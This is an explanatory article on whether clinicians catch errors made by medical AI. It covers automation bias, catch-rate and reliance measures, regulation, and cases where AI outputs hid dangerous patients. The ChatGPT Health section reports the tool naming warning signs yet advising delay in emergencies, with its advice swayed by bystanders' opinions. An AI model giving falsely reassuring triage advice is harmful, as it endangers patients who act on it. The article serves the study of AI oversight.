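# Can physicians catch the cases that medical AI gets wrong? Clinician oversight of AI diagnosis and triage

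## What is a clinician asked to check when signing off an AI recommendation?

In clinician oversight of medical AI, a doctor, nurse or other health professional reviews an AI system's output before it affects a patient's care. Hospitals and clinics use AI to read scans, estimate risk, rank patients by urgency, suggest diagnoses and draft notes, and they rely on this review to catch its mistakes. The review usually ends in a sign-off, the clinician's formal acceptance of the output, after which it counts as the clinician's own decision or record. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from decision-maker to reviewer, accepting, rejecting or revising what the AI has produced where they used to diagnose and write from scratch.

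*Clinician in the loop*, an analysis in *The BMJ* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which an endocrinologist doing a routine thyroid ultrasound finds a nodule that looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's reading, the patient may go through needless and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable.

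If the doctor is right, the patient is a misdescribed case, meaning someone for whom the AI's label, score, urgency level or text is wrong in a way that matters for care. The error here is a false alarm, which at least draws attention. A missed cancer would be more dangerous. If the software had rated a cancerous nodule as benign, accepting its reading would have required no biopsy or paperwork, and nothing on the screen would have prompted a second look.

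Whether clinicians catch an AI's errors is a separate question from whether patients do better with AI and clinician together than with either alone. A doctor who misses most of an AI's errors might still do better with it than without it, if the AI is right often enough where the doctor is wrong. Adding a human reviewer also doesn't always improve on the AI's performance. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, cites complex medical reasoning tasks on which large language models (AI systems that learn from text and write answers, summaries and advice) scored higher alone than people with access to them. These tasks test only reasoning, so they leave out much of clinical practice.

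### Four kinds of output

What a clinician can check depends on what the AI produces and on how much of the underlying evidence is within reach.

When AI reads medical images, the clinician sees a scan with a mark on it, a category such as "highly suspicious", or no mark at all. The evidence for checking the result is about as good as any in this field, because the clinician can see the image the software analysed, often with earlier scans beside it, and a trained reader can judge it without the software. But a mark around one nodule draws attention to that nodule. A tumour that the software missed has no mark, so to find it the radiologist has to read the whole image as if the software were not there.

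The clinician sees a risk score or urgency level as a number, a colour or a place in a queue. It might be a probability of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a triage category that sets how long the patient waits. The clinician can check the patient, the pulse and the blood tests, but usually cannot redo the calculation, and the event that the score predicts has not happened yet. A clinician who disagrees must therefore weigh an impression against a number, with no image to settle the question. Outside scrutiny may also be limited. Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that risk scores in emergency departments are often locally developed and unregulated, whereas diagnostic AI in radiology falls under the rules for medical devices.

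Written diagnostic advice, which now comes mostly from language models, lists possible diagnoses or recommends a next step, with reasons in fluent prose. The clinician can check it against the patient's history, the physical examination, the test results and published guidelines. But the advice depends on what somebody typed in, so if the clinician left out a symptom, the model may give a coherent answer that doesn't fit the patient. Functional fixedness, psychologists' term for difficulty in thinking past the most obvious solution, can also weaken the check. AHRQ warns that once an AI has suggested a plausible diagnosis, clinicians may be less likely to consider rarer ones, even when the case calls for it.

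The fourth kind is a drafted document, such as a visit note, a discharge summary, or a reply to a patient's message. The clinician can check the draft against the chart, their own memory of the visit, and a recording if the system keeps one. But people remember information better when they have produced it themselves, so AHRQ infers that clinicians who use ambient scribes (software that listens to a visit and writes the note) may recall fewer details about the patient. A missing detail is harder to notice than a false statement because it isn't in the draft, and the clinician has to remember it or find it in the chart.

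One product can combine several of these kinds, and the combination changes what a clinician confirms by signing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which decision-support programs count as medical devices. Some software drafts a report summary from the radiologist's own findings, while other software analyses the image and generates the findings before drafting the summary. A radiologist who signs the first sort of draft compares it with conclusions already reached. A proper check of the second sort means reading the scan, because no human has reached a conclusion yet.

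### Orders of work

The same output can reach the clinician at different moments, and the order affects how independent the check is.

When the AI goes first, the clinician sees its output on opening the case. This is quick, and it suits scores and urgency levels, which are of little use if they arrive late. But the clinician never forms an opinion independent of the AI's, so if the two agree, nobody can tell afterwards whether the clinician judged the case or deferred to the AI.

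In the reverse order, the clinician commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, a clinical trial, used this order. Its 20 participants, who ranged from medical students to physicians experienced in ultrasound, each scanned the same five volunteers with thyroid nodules. They graded every nodule on EU-TIRADS, a European scale of suspicion for cancer, then ran an AI tool called S-Detect on it and reconsidered their grade. Only one of the five nodules was malignant, so the trial offers little evidence about missed cancers. But the design does record each participant's grade before and after seeing the AI's answer, which is necessary for measuring reliance on AI.

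In some settings the AI acts as a second reader. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram separately. A programme can replace one of them with software and have another radiologist settle disagreements. A human then reviews the AI's reading only if the two readings differ, so a cancer that both call normal is missed.

For documents, the AI usually writes a draft and the clinician then signs it. This resembles the AI-first order, except that the draft already looks complete when the clinician receives it, and signing takes one click, which is less effort than making any correction.

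Finally, the AI can remove cases from human review by classing some scans as normal, so that no clinician reads them. No clinician signs off on the individual patient's result, and the people who choose the threshold and audit the results later provide the oversight instead. Professional bodies have been cautious about AI that works without a doctor. When the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists released its position statements on autonomous and generative AI, New Zealand Doctor reported the College's view that AI needs specialist oversight when it plays a part in treating patients (*AI used for treatment must have doctor oversight, says College*).

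### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. The term recurs throughout the medical literature, but it comes from research on how people supervise automatic systems, which began long before hospitals had AI. An emergency doctor shows automation bias when they see that a patient is confused and breathing fast but let a low sepsis score outweigh those signs.

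Complacency is a failure of attention in which people monitor a system poorly, especially one that is nearly always right. A family doctor who has signed hundreds of accurate AI-drafted notes may skim the next one and miss that it leaves out a penicillin allergy. Improving the AI does not remove this problem and may worsen it, since AHRQ expects vigilance to fade when errors are rare. If one draft in 200 contains a dangerous error and a doctor signs 20 drafts a day, the doctor will meet such an error about once every ten working days, and careful reading in between will turn up nothing dangerous.

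Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong AI advice, as when the endocrinologist sends a patient with a harmless cyst for biopsy because the software flagged it. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the AI did not point it out, as when a radiologist misses a small lung tumour on an image the software left unmarked. False reassurance can lead to either. A doctor might discharge a patient because of a wrongly low score (a commission error) or never examine the patient closely because no alert appeared (an omission error).

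The FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information, and AHRQ lists heavy workload as another cause. AHRQ also notes that hospitals often bring in AI to reduce clinicians' mental load, but clinicians may get that relief by reviewing less carefully. Fully checking a risk score or a scan can take as long as doing the work unaided, so a careful review can cancel out the time the AI saves. Clinicians are also likely to check less carefully when the AI agrees with what they already suspected, because of confirmation bias, which makes errors shared by the clinician and the AI the hardest to catch.

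### What the rules assume of the reviewer

Toro-Tobon and colleagues report that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. They call the assumption behind this recommendation fragile because clinicians who are already short of time and attention must reliably detect the errors of complex systems while also caring for patients.

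In American law the clinician's ability to check decides how closely the FDA looks at the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software falls outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
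- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

For software that meets the criteria, the clinician's review in effect replaces the regulator's. To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, method, data and validation results in plain language, and that the output alert the clinician to missing or corrupted values for the individual patient. The FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it does not specify what share of errors reviewers must catch.

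The FDA accepts that some checks are unrealistic. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can therefore be exempt from device regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. The FDA also treats software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into care pathways more leniently than software that does so after an injury. Clinicians still use the more strictly regulated tools, with device regulation as a safeguard in addition to their own review.

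The FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria are law. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, by the law firm Covington (2026), criticises the FDA for leaving "time critical" undefined. *FDA loosens the reins*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte (2026), concludes that the 6 January changes let more products reach the market without FDA review, which puts more weight on the clinician's review.

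WHO published its guidance on large multimodal models (models that take in more than one type of data, such as text and images) on 18 January 2024 (Baker McKenzie, 2024, *WHO Releases AI Ethics and Governance Guidance*). The guidance consists of recommendations, many of them to governments, so it has no date of application. WHO warns that automation bias can lead professionals to overlook errors they would otherwise have found, or to hand difficult choices to the model, according to *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* in the medical laboratory magazine MLO.

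The European Union has gone further by addressing automation bias in law. Article 14 of its AI Act (2024 wording, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on it. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect many diagnostic tools, decision-support systems and triage algorithms to count as high-risk. They also cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

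Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Developers have a duty to enable awareness of the bias, which is easier to fulfil than a duty to reduce it. A warning in a manual or a training module might suffice, but a radiologist who knows about the bias may still be subject to it.

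None of these high-risk obligations applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also relaxed employers' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and now requires them to take measures to support that understanding.

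The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, as Taylor Wessing (2026) explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection bodies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients.

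## How can oversight be measured, and when does it count as working?

The most direct measure of oversight is the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewing clinician corrects. If an AI tool labels 50 cancers benign and radiologists correct 20 of those errors, their catch rate is 40%.

Missed cancers and false alarms need separate catch rates. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had radiologists review mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The reviewers corrected 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of their 52 missed cancers (38%). A combined rate of 48% would mostly reflect the false alarms, which are less dangerous.

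The catch rate doesn't show why an error got through. A radiologist who misses a tumour after the AI has called the scan normal may have deferred to the AI, or may be someone who would have missed it anyway. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the radiologist would have decided alone.

### Reliance measures

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get this information by asking people to answer twice, once before they see the AI's advice and once after. They then calculate two ratios:

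- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.
- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.

Measuring oversight requires both relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, because either is easy to maximise alone. A doctor who always ignores the AI scores 100% on self-reliance and zero on AI reliance, and a doctor who always accepts its advice scores the reverse.

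Both ratios exclude cases where the clinician's first answer matches the AI's advice because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, these cases don't show whether the clinician relied on the AI. The ratios therefore leave out cases where the clinician and the AI overlook the same tumour, which the catch rate counts as failures.

Asking clinicians for an answer before showing them the AI's advice also changes the task. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before seeing the AI's advice, and that people may stick to an answer they have already given. Two-step experiments may therefore overstate how well clinicians resist wrong advice when the AI's advice comes first.

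*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. For example, Schemmer and colleagues accept that a clinician who is right less often than the AI, and who cannot tell its good advice from its bad advice, should always follow it. Always following it gives the best results available to that clinician, but a relative self-reliance of zero. A low score can therefore come from following the AI too readily or from being unable to recognise its errors, and the paper proposes measuring the loss from each separately.

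### Why average accuracy can mislead

Most experiments report a simpler measure, the accuracy of final decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, of which 16 reported this measure and nine reported relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so little of this research involves people doing their own jobs.

Accuracy can rise without any improvement in checking. Schoeffer and colleagues consider people who cannot tell right advice from wrong and who follow a proportion *A* of an AI's recommendations. If the AI is right with probability *p*, their expected accuracy is:

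*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)

If an AI is right 70% of the time, people who follow half of its recommendations are right 50% of the time. If they follow 90%, their accuracy rises to 66%, although they are no better at spotting its errors.

Two groups can also reach the same accuracy in opposite ways. In another of Schoeffer and colleagues' hypothetical cases, the same AI gives 100 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and both groups make 60 correct decisions. One group overrides all 30 wrong recommendations but also 40 correct ones. The other overrides only ten recommendations, all of them correct, so it catches none of the AI's errors.

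Experiments with real participants show similar patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help, but their relative self-reliance was only 64.6%.

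Accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who saw the advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%.

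If the advice had been right 86% of the time and they had responded to it the same way, their accuracy would have risen to about 65%. This assumes that their first answers were equally good whether the AI was right or wrong, and that they kept an answer when the AI agreed. The same behaviour can therefore look harmful or helpful depending on the share of cases the AI gets right.

### Two standards of success

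*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes that oversight may count as successful if the clinician and AI together do better than the AI alone or no worse than the clinician alone. In the paper's experiment on heart sounds, clinicians working with the AI did worse than unaided clinicians once the AI became unreliable. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires the pair to do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

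An invented example shows how far the two standards can diverge. Suppose 100 patients have a dangerous condition and a clinician working alone misses 20 of them. An AI tool flags 90 and wrongly labels the other ten as safe. The clinician reviews all 100 and confirms 95% of the 90 flagged cases, missing 4.5 on average. The total number missed then depends on how many of the other ten the clinician catches.

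| Catch rate | Missed among the 90 flagged | Missed among the 10 misdescribed | Missed in total | Better than the AI alone (10 missed)? | Better than the clinician alone (20 missed)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 | No | Yes |
| 0% | 4.5 | 10 | 14.5 | No | Yes |

With a catch rate of 20%, the clinician catches only two of the ten patients the AI misses and wrongly dismisses 4.5 whom the AI flagged correctly. Together they miss 12.5 patients, which is fewer than the 20 the clinician would miss alone but more than the 10 the AI would miss alone. Even a clinician who caught none of the AI's errors would miss fewer patients with this AI than without it. A hospital therefore can't infer from better results after adopting an AI that its clinicians are catching the AI's errors.

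The result depends on the quality of the AI. Let *s* be the AI's sensitivity (the share of dangerous cases it flags), *c* the share of correct flags that the clinician confirms, *k* the catch rate, and *u* the clinician's unaided sensitivity. The pair's sensitivity is:

*s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *k*

Provided that *c* is larger than *k*, this exceeds the clinician's unaided sensitivity when:

*s* > (*u* − *k*) / (*c* − *k*)

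With the 20% catch rate, the right-hand side is (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 0.80, so the AI's sensitivity must exceed 80%. If a faulty update lowered it to 70% and the clinician's behaviour stayed the same, the pair would miss 27.5 patients, 7.5 more than the clinician alone. A low catch rate does little harm while the AI works well, but it leads to more missed cases if the AI gets worse.

For the pair to beat the AI alone, the catch rate must satisfy:

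*k* > *s* × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *s*)

In the example, this is 45%. With an AI that flags 95% of dangerous cases, it would be 95%. As the AI improves, the clinician has fewer errors to catch and more correct flags that they could wrongly dismiss, so human review becomes harder to justify by this standard.

The example counts only missed cases. A clinician who sent every patient for further tests would miss nobody, so a full assessment also needs specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the clinician correctly clears.

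### Why the errors are not independent

A clinician who finds 80% of dangerous cases alone will also find 80% of those the AI misses only if the clinician's errors are independent of the AI's. The example's 80% catch rate assumes this independence, but there are two reasons to doubt it.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) note in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that lesions radiologists struggle to diagnose on mammograms are also difficult for AI. They also cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each ran a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

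Suppose the clinician in the example would still miss 20 of the 100 patients alone, but six of those 20 are among the AI's ten misses. If their misses were independent, the expected overlap would be two. Even if the AI had no influence on the clinician, the catch rate could then be only 40%, and the pair would miss 10.5 patients instead of 6.5. If the clinician would instead have found all ten of the AI's misses alone, and the AI's output did not sway them, the pair would miss only 4.5.

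The other reason is that clinicians and AI influence each other. If the clinician would have found four of the AI's ten misses alone but defers to the AI on two of them, the catch rate falls to 20% and relative self-reliance is 50%. Of the eight errors that get through, six were too difficult for the clinician to catch alone and two result from deference. A hospital that looked only at the catch rate might blame all eight on careless review.

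Clinicians can also influence the AI. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases sampled from a randomised trial, in which a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A second opinion adds little when the AI largely repeats the diagnoses it was meant to check.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that, before adopting a language model, hospitals measure how often the model and their clinicians are wrong on the same cases. Clinicians would record a diagnosis without AI, the model would process the same cases, and evaluators would count how often each was wrong alone and how often both were wrong. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), but both are wrong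 in 1.5%, about twice as many.

Such audits need many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model unless the whole confidence interval for joint errors is below 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000. They know of no hospital that has published a count of joint errors for a language model on the hospital's own cases.

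### What planted errors can show

Ordinary practice provides few AI errors to study. In North America, screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. If an AI flags 90% of cancers, researchers would have to follow 250,000 to 333,000 women to collect 100 misses. Chanda and colleagues relied on errors their language model made on its own, and had only 48 decisions out of 736 in which the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. When a radiologist and an AI both miss a cancer, it may go unnoticed until it causes symptoms or appears on a later scan.

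To measure oversight, researchers take cases with a known diagnosis and deliberately show participants wrong advice on some of them, often 30 to 50%. If they also randomly assign right, wrong or no advice, they can attribute differences in the answers to the advice. They can also test whether changing the screen or the order of work helps people resist the same wrong advice.

These experiments cannot show how many patients an AI tool will harm, because the researchers chose the error rate. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, human readers and AI models looked for 127 errors, planted at a higher rate than errors occur in ordinary reports (117 in 800, or 14.6%). The paper acknowledges this limit by describing its results as "stress-tested detection capability".

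The results also depend on which AI errors a study uses. When researchers attach wrong labels to easy cases, clinicians have a good chance of noticing the errors, but they may also defer to the AI and abandon a correct answer they would likely have reached alone. If the AI's errors in practice fall mostly on hard cases, clinicians will catch fewer of them, but deference will account for a smaller share of the misses. Studies that select especially persuasive errors may make clinicians look worse than they are.

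### The rare-target effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory study in which participants missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the trials, 16% when they appeared in one trial in ten, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. This seems to happen because people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target.

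Radiologists show a similar pattern in a real clinic. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a screening service over nine months, so that about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

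The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the number of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. The comparison is good evidence that performance on a set full of cancers overstates performance in screening, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

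Wrong computer marks also do more harm when targets are rare. Kunar cites an experiment that found this when people searched for a letter T among Ls with the help of computer cues. Separately, rare AI errors may make clinicians complacent, and the research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) also links complacency to low failure rates. Participants who see the AI fail in a third of cases have good reason to stay alert, whereas a clinician whose AI fails once in 200 cases has little. Both effects suggest that planted-error experiments overstate how often clinicians catch AI errors in practice.

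Adding a second reviewer may not fully solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that reviewers who all see few positive cases can develop the same bias, so their errors become correlated.

Comparisons with unaided clinicians can also be biased in the opposite direction, because clinicians without AI also catch a larger share of dangerous cases when those cases are common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had found 61% of these cancers. The study radiologists found 81% without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

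Radiologists using AI found 23 fewer cancers than the study's own baseline but 52 more than the original screening. Neither figure shows how AI would affect routine screening. The 81% baseline came with many more false alarms than the original screening, with a specificity of 67% instead of 98%, and the original readers were different people who could see more of each woman's history. An experiment like this can make AI look harmful because the unaided readers are unusually alert.

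Laboratory conditions can also lower the catch rate, because participants often cannot examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose an error in practice. But Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder in real clinics than in their experiment.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the study's method for routine audits by adding cases with known diagnoses to radiologists' normal work. Radiologists would not know which cases were tests, and dangerous cases would stay rare. The audits could also measure how often radiologists catch AI errors if some of the added cases were ones the hospital's AI had got wrong. They take considerable work because staff must create fictitious patient records and keep the test results out of the official ones.

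## How can a system's output hide a dangerous case?

When an AI output makes a dangerous case look safe, what a reviewer would need to see to notice the error depends on its cause. The medical literature documents at least six causes. Three concern what a risk score learns to predict, and the others concern the description of the patient that the system receives, the text it writes, and the difficulty of the case.

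### Asthma as a sign of safety

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that one model, a set of readable rules, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors consider asthma dangerous for pneumonia patients, but the hospitals in the data usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

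The rule described the records correctly. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients among them had received the same intensive care. The danger would have come from using the score to send low-risk patients home, because asthma patients would then have lost the treatment that made them look low-risk.

The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, whose reasoning nobody could read. The researchers decided not to use it on patients. They knew about the asthma pattern only because they had seen it in the readable model, and the network might have learned other patterns that nobody had thought to look for. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model whose terms could be inspected to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did a history of chest pain.

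A doctor reviewing a low score for one of these patients could have caught the error by seeing "asthma" in the chart, but only if the doctor also understood what the score measures. A low score means that the patient is unlikely to die given the care such patients usually get, which is easy to misread as meaning that the patient is safe to send home.

### Cost in place of illness

A score can also go wrong when its developer trains it to predict a convenient substitute for what doctors want to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a commercial score that American health systems used to select patients for extra support. The developer had trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

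The score did not use race as an input. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so the score made them look healthier than they were. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

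A conventional accuracy check would have missed this, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The problem was the choice to predict costs. The researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the excess of illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

The evidence that contradicted the score was in each patient's chart. A family doctor who knew that a patient had diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease could have seen that a middling score was too low. Only someone comparing thousands of patients could have seen the wider pattern. The score also influenced which patients got a review, because the programme asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile. A sick patient below that line might never have been considered.

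### A sepsis score that follows clinicians' suspicions

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a sepsis model into its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It generated alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). An alert could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, but the model flagged only 183 such patients (7% of those with sepsis).

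A later Michigan study suggests why the model added so little. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 50%. The model scored 87% with predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62% with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for suspected serious infection.

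This is probably because the model drew on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as orders for tests and antibiotics. If no doctor suspects sepsis, nobody orders a culture or an antibiotic, so the score stays low and seems to confirm that the patient doesn't have it.

The news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. The Michigan figures are for the original version, so they don't measure how well the new one works. But they are a reason for hospitals to check how any sepsis score performs before clinicians have acted.

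A reviewer who saw a wrongly low score could still have checked the patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and alertness. But early in the illness these might be only slightly abnormal, and no conclusive test result would be available yet.

### A story that plays danger down

Language models that advise on urgency work from a written account of the patient, so they may give reassuring advice when the account is reassuring. The best-known test of this examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. No clinician reviews its advice before the user reads it. OpenAI said the product was meant partly to help people judge how urgently to see a clinician, but also that it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

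In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 30 medical scenarios they wrote. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and another that added test results and examination findings. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient reported someone else's opinion of the symptoms, which produced 960 responses in total. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct levels using published guidelines.

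ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also gave overly urgent advice in 65% of cases that the physicians considered safe to watch at home. It was most accurate in the middle of the range, at 93% for patients who needed to see a doctor within weeks.

In many of the missed emergencies, ChatGPT Health identified the danger in its explanation but still advised waiting. In one scenario, a 36-year-old with asthma was still wheezing after four doses of a rescue inhaler, and blood tests showed slightly raised carbon dioxide. People normally breathe fast during an asthma attack, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health called it "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but added that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In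 the other emergency scenario, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), it named the condition but described it as early or mild and cited normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring.

Patients could not have used the tool's stated confidence to spot these errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that the tool's average confidence was 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and that the difference disappeared once they adjusted for how hard each vignette was.

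The 52% figure comes from 64 responses about only two emergencies, asthma and ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because changing a patient's race or sex hardly affected the advice. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. They concluded that it recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing.

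#### What other people's opinions changed

The study's abstract reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) for changes in advice when family or friends minimised the symptoms. This applies only to borderline cases, in which the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Adding another person's opinion raised the share of responses that differed from the tool's usual advice from 3.3% to 13.3%, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.5 when calculated directly. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes.

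The opinions included false alarms as well as false reassurance, and the odds ratio counts changes in both directions. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, and eight of the 40 occurred without any added opinion. Of the 32 responses that changed after an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In cases with one correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with an added opinion (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), but the difference could be due to chance. The test therefore shows that a friend's remark can change the system's answer in a borderline case, but not that it can hide a clear emergency.

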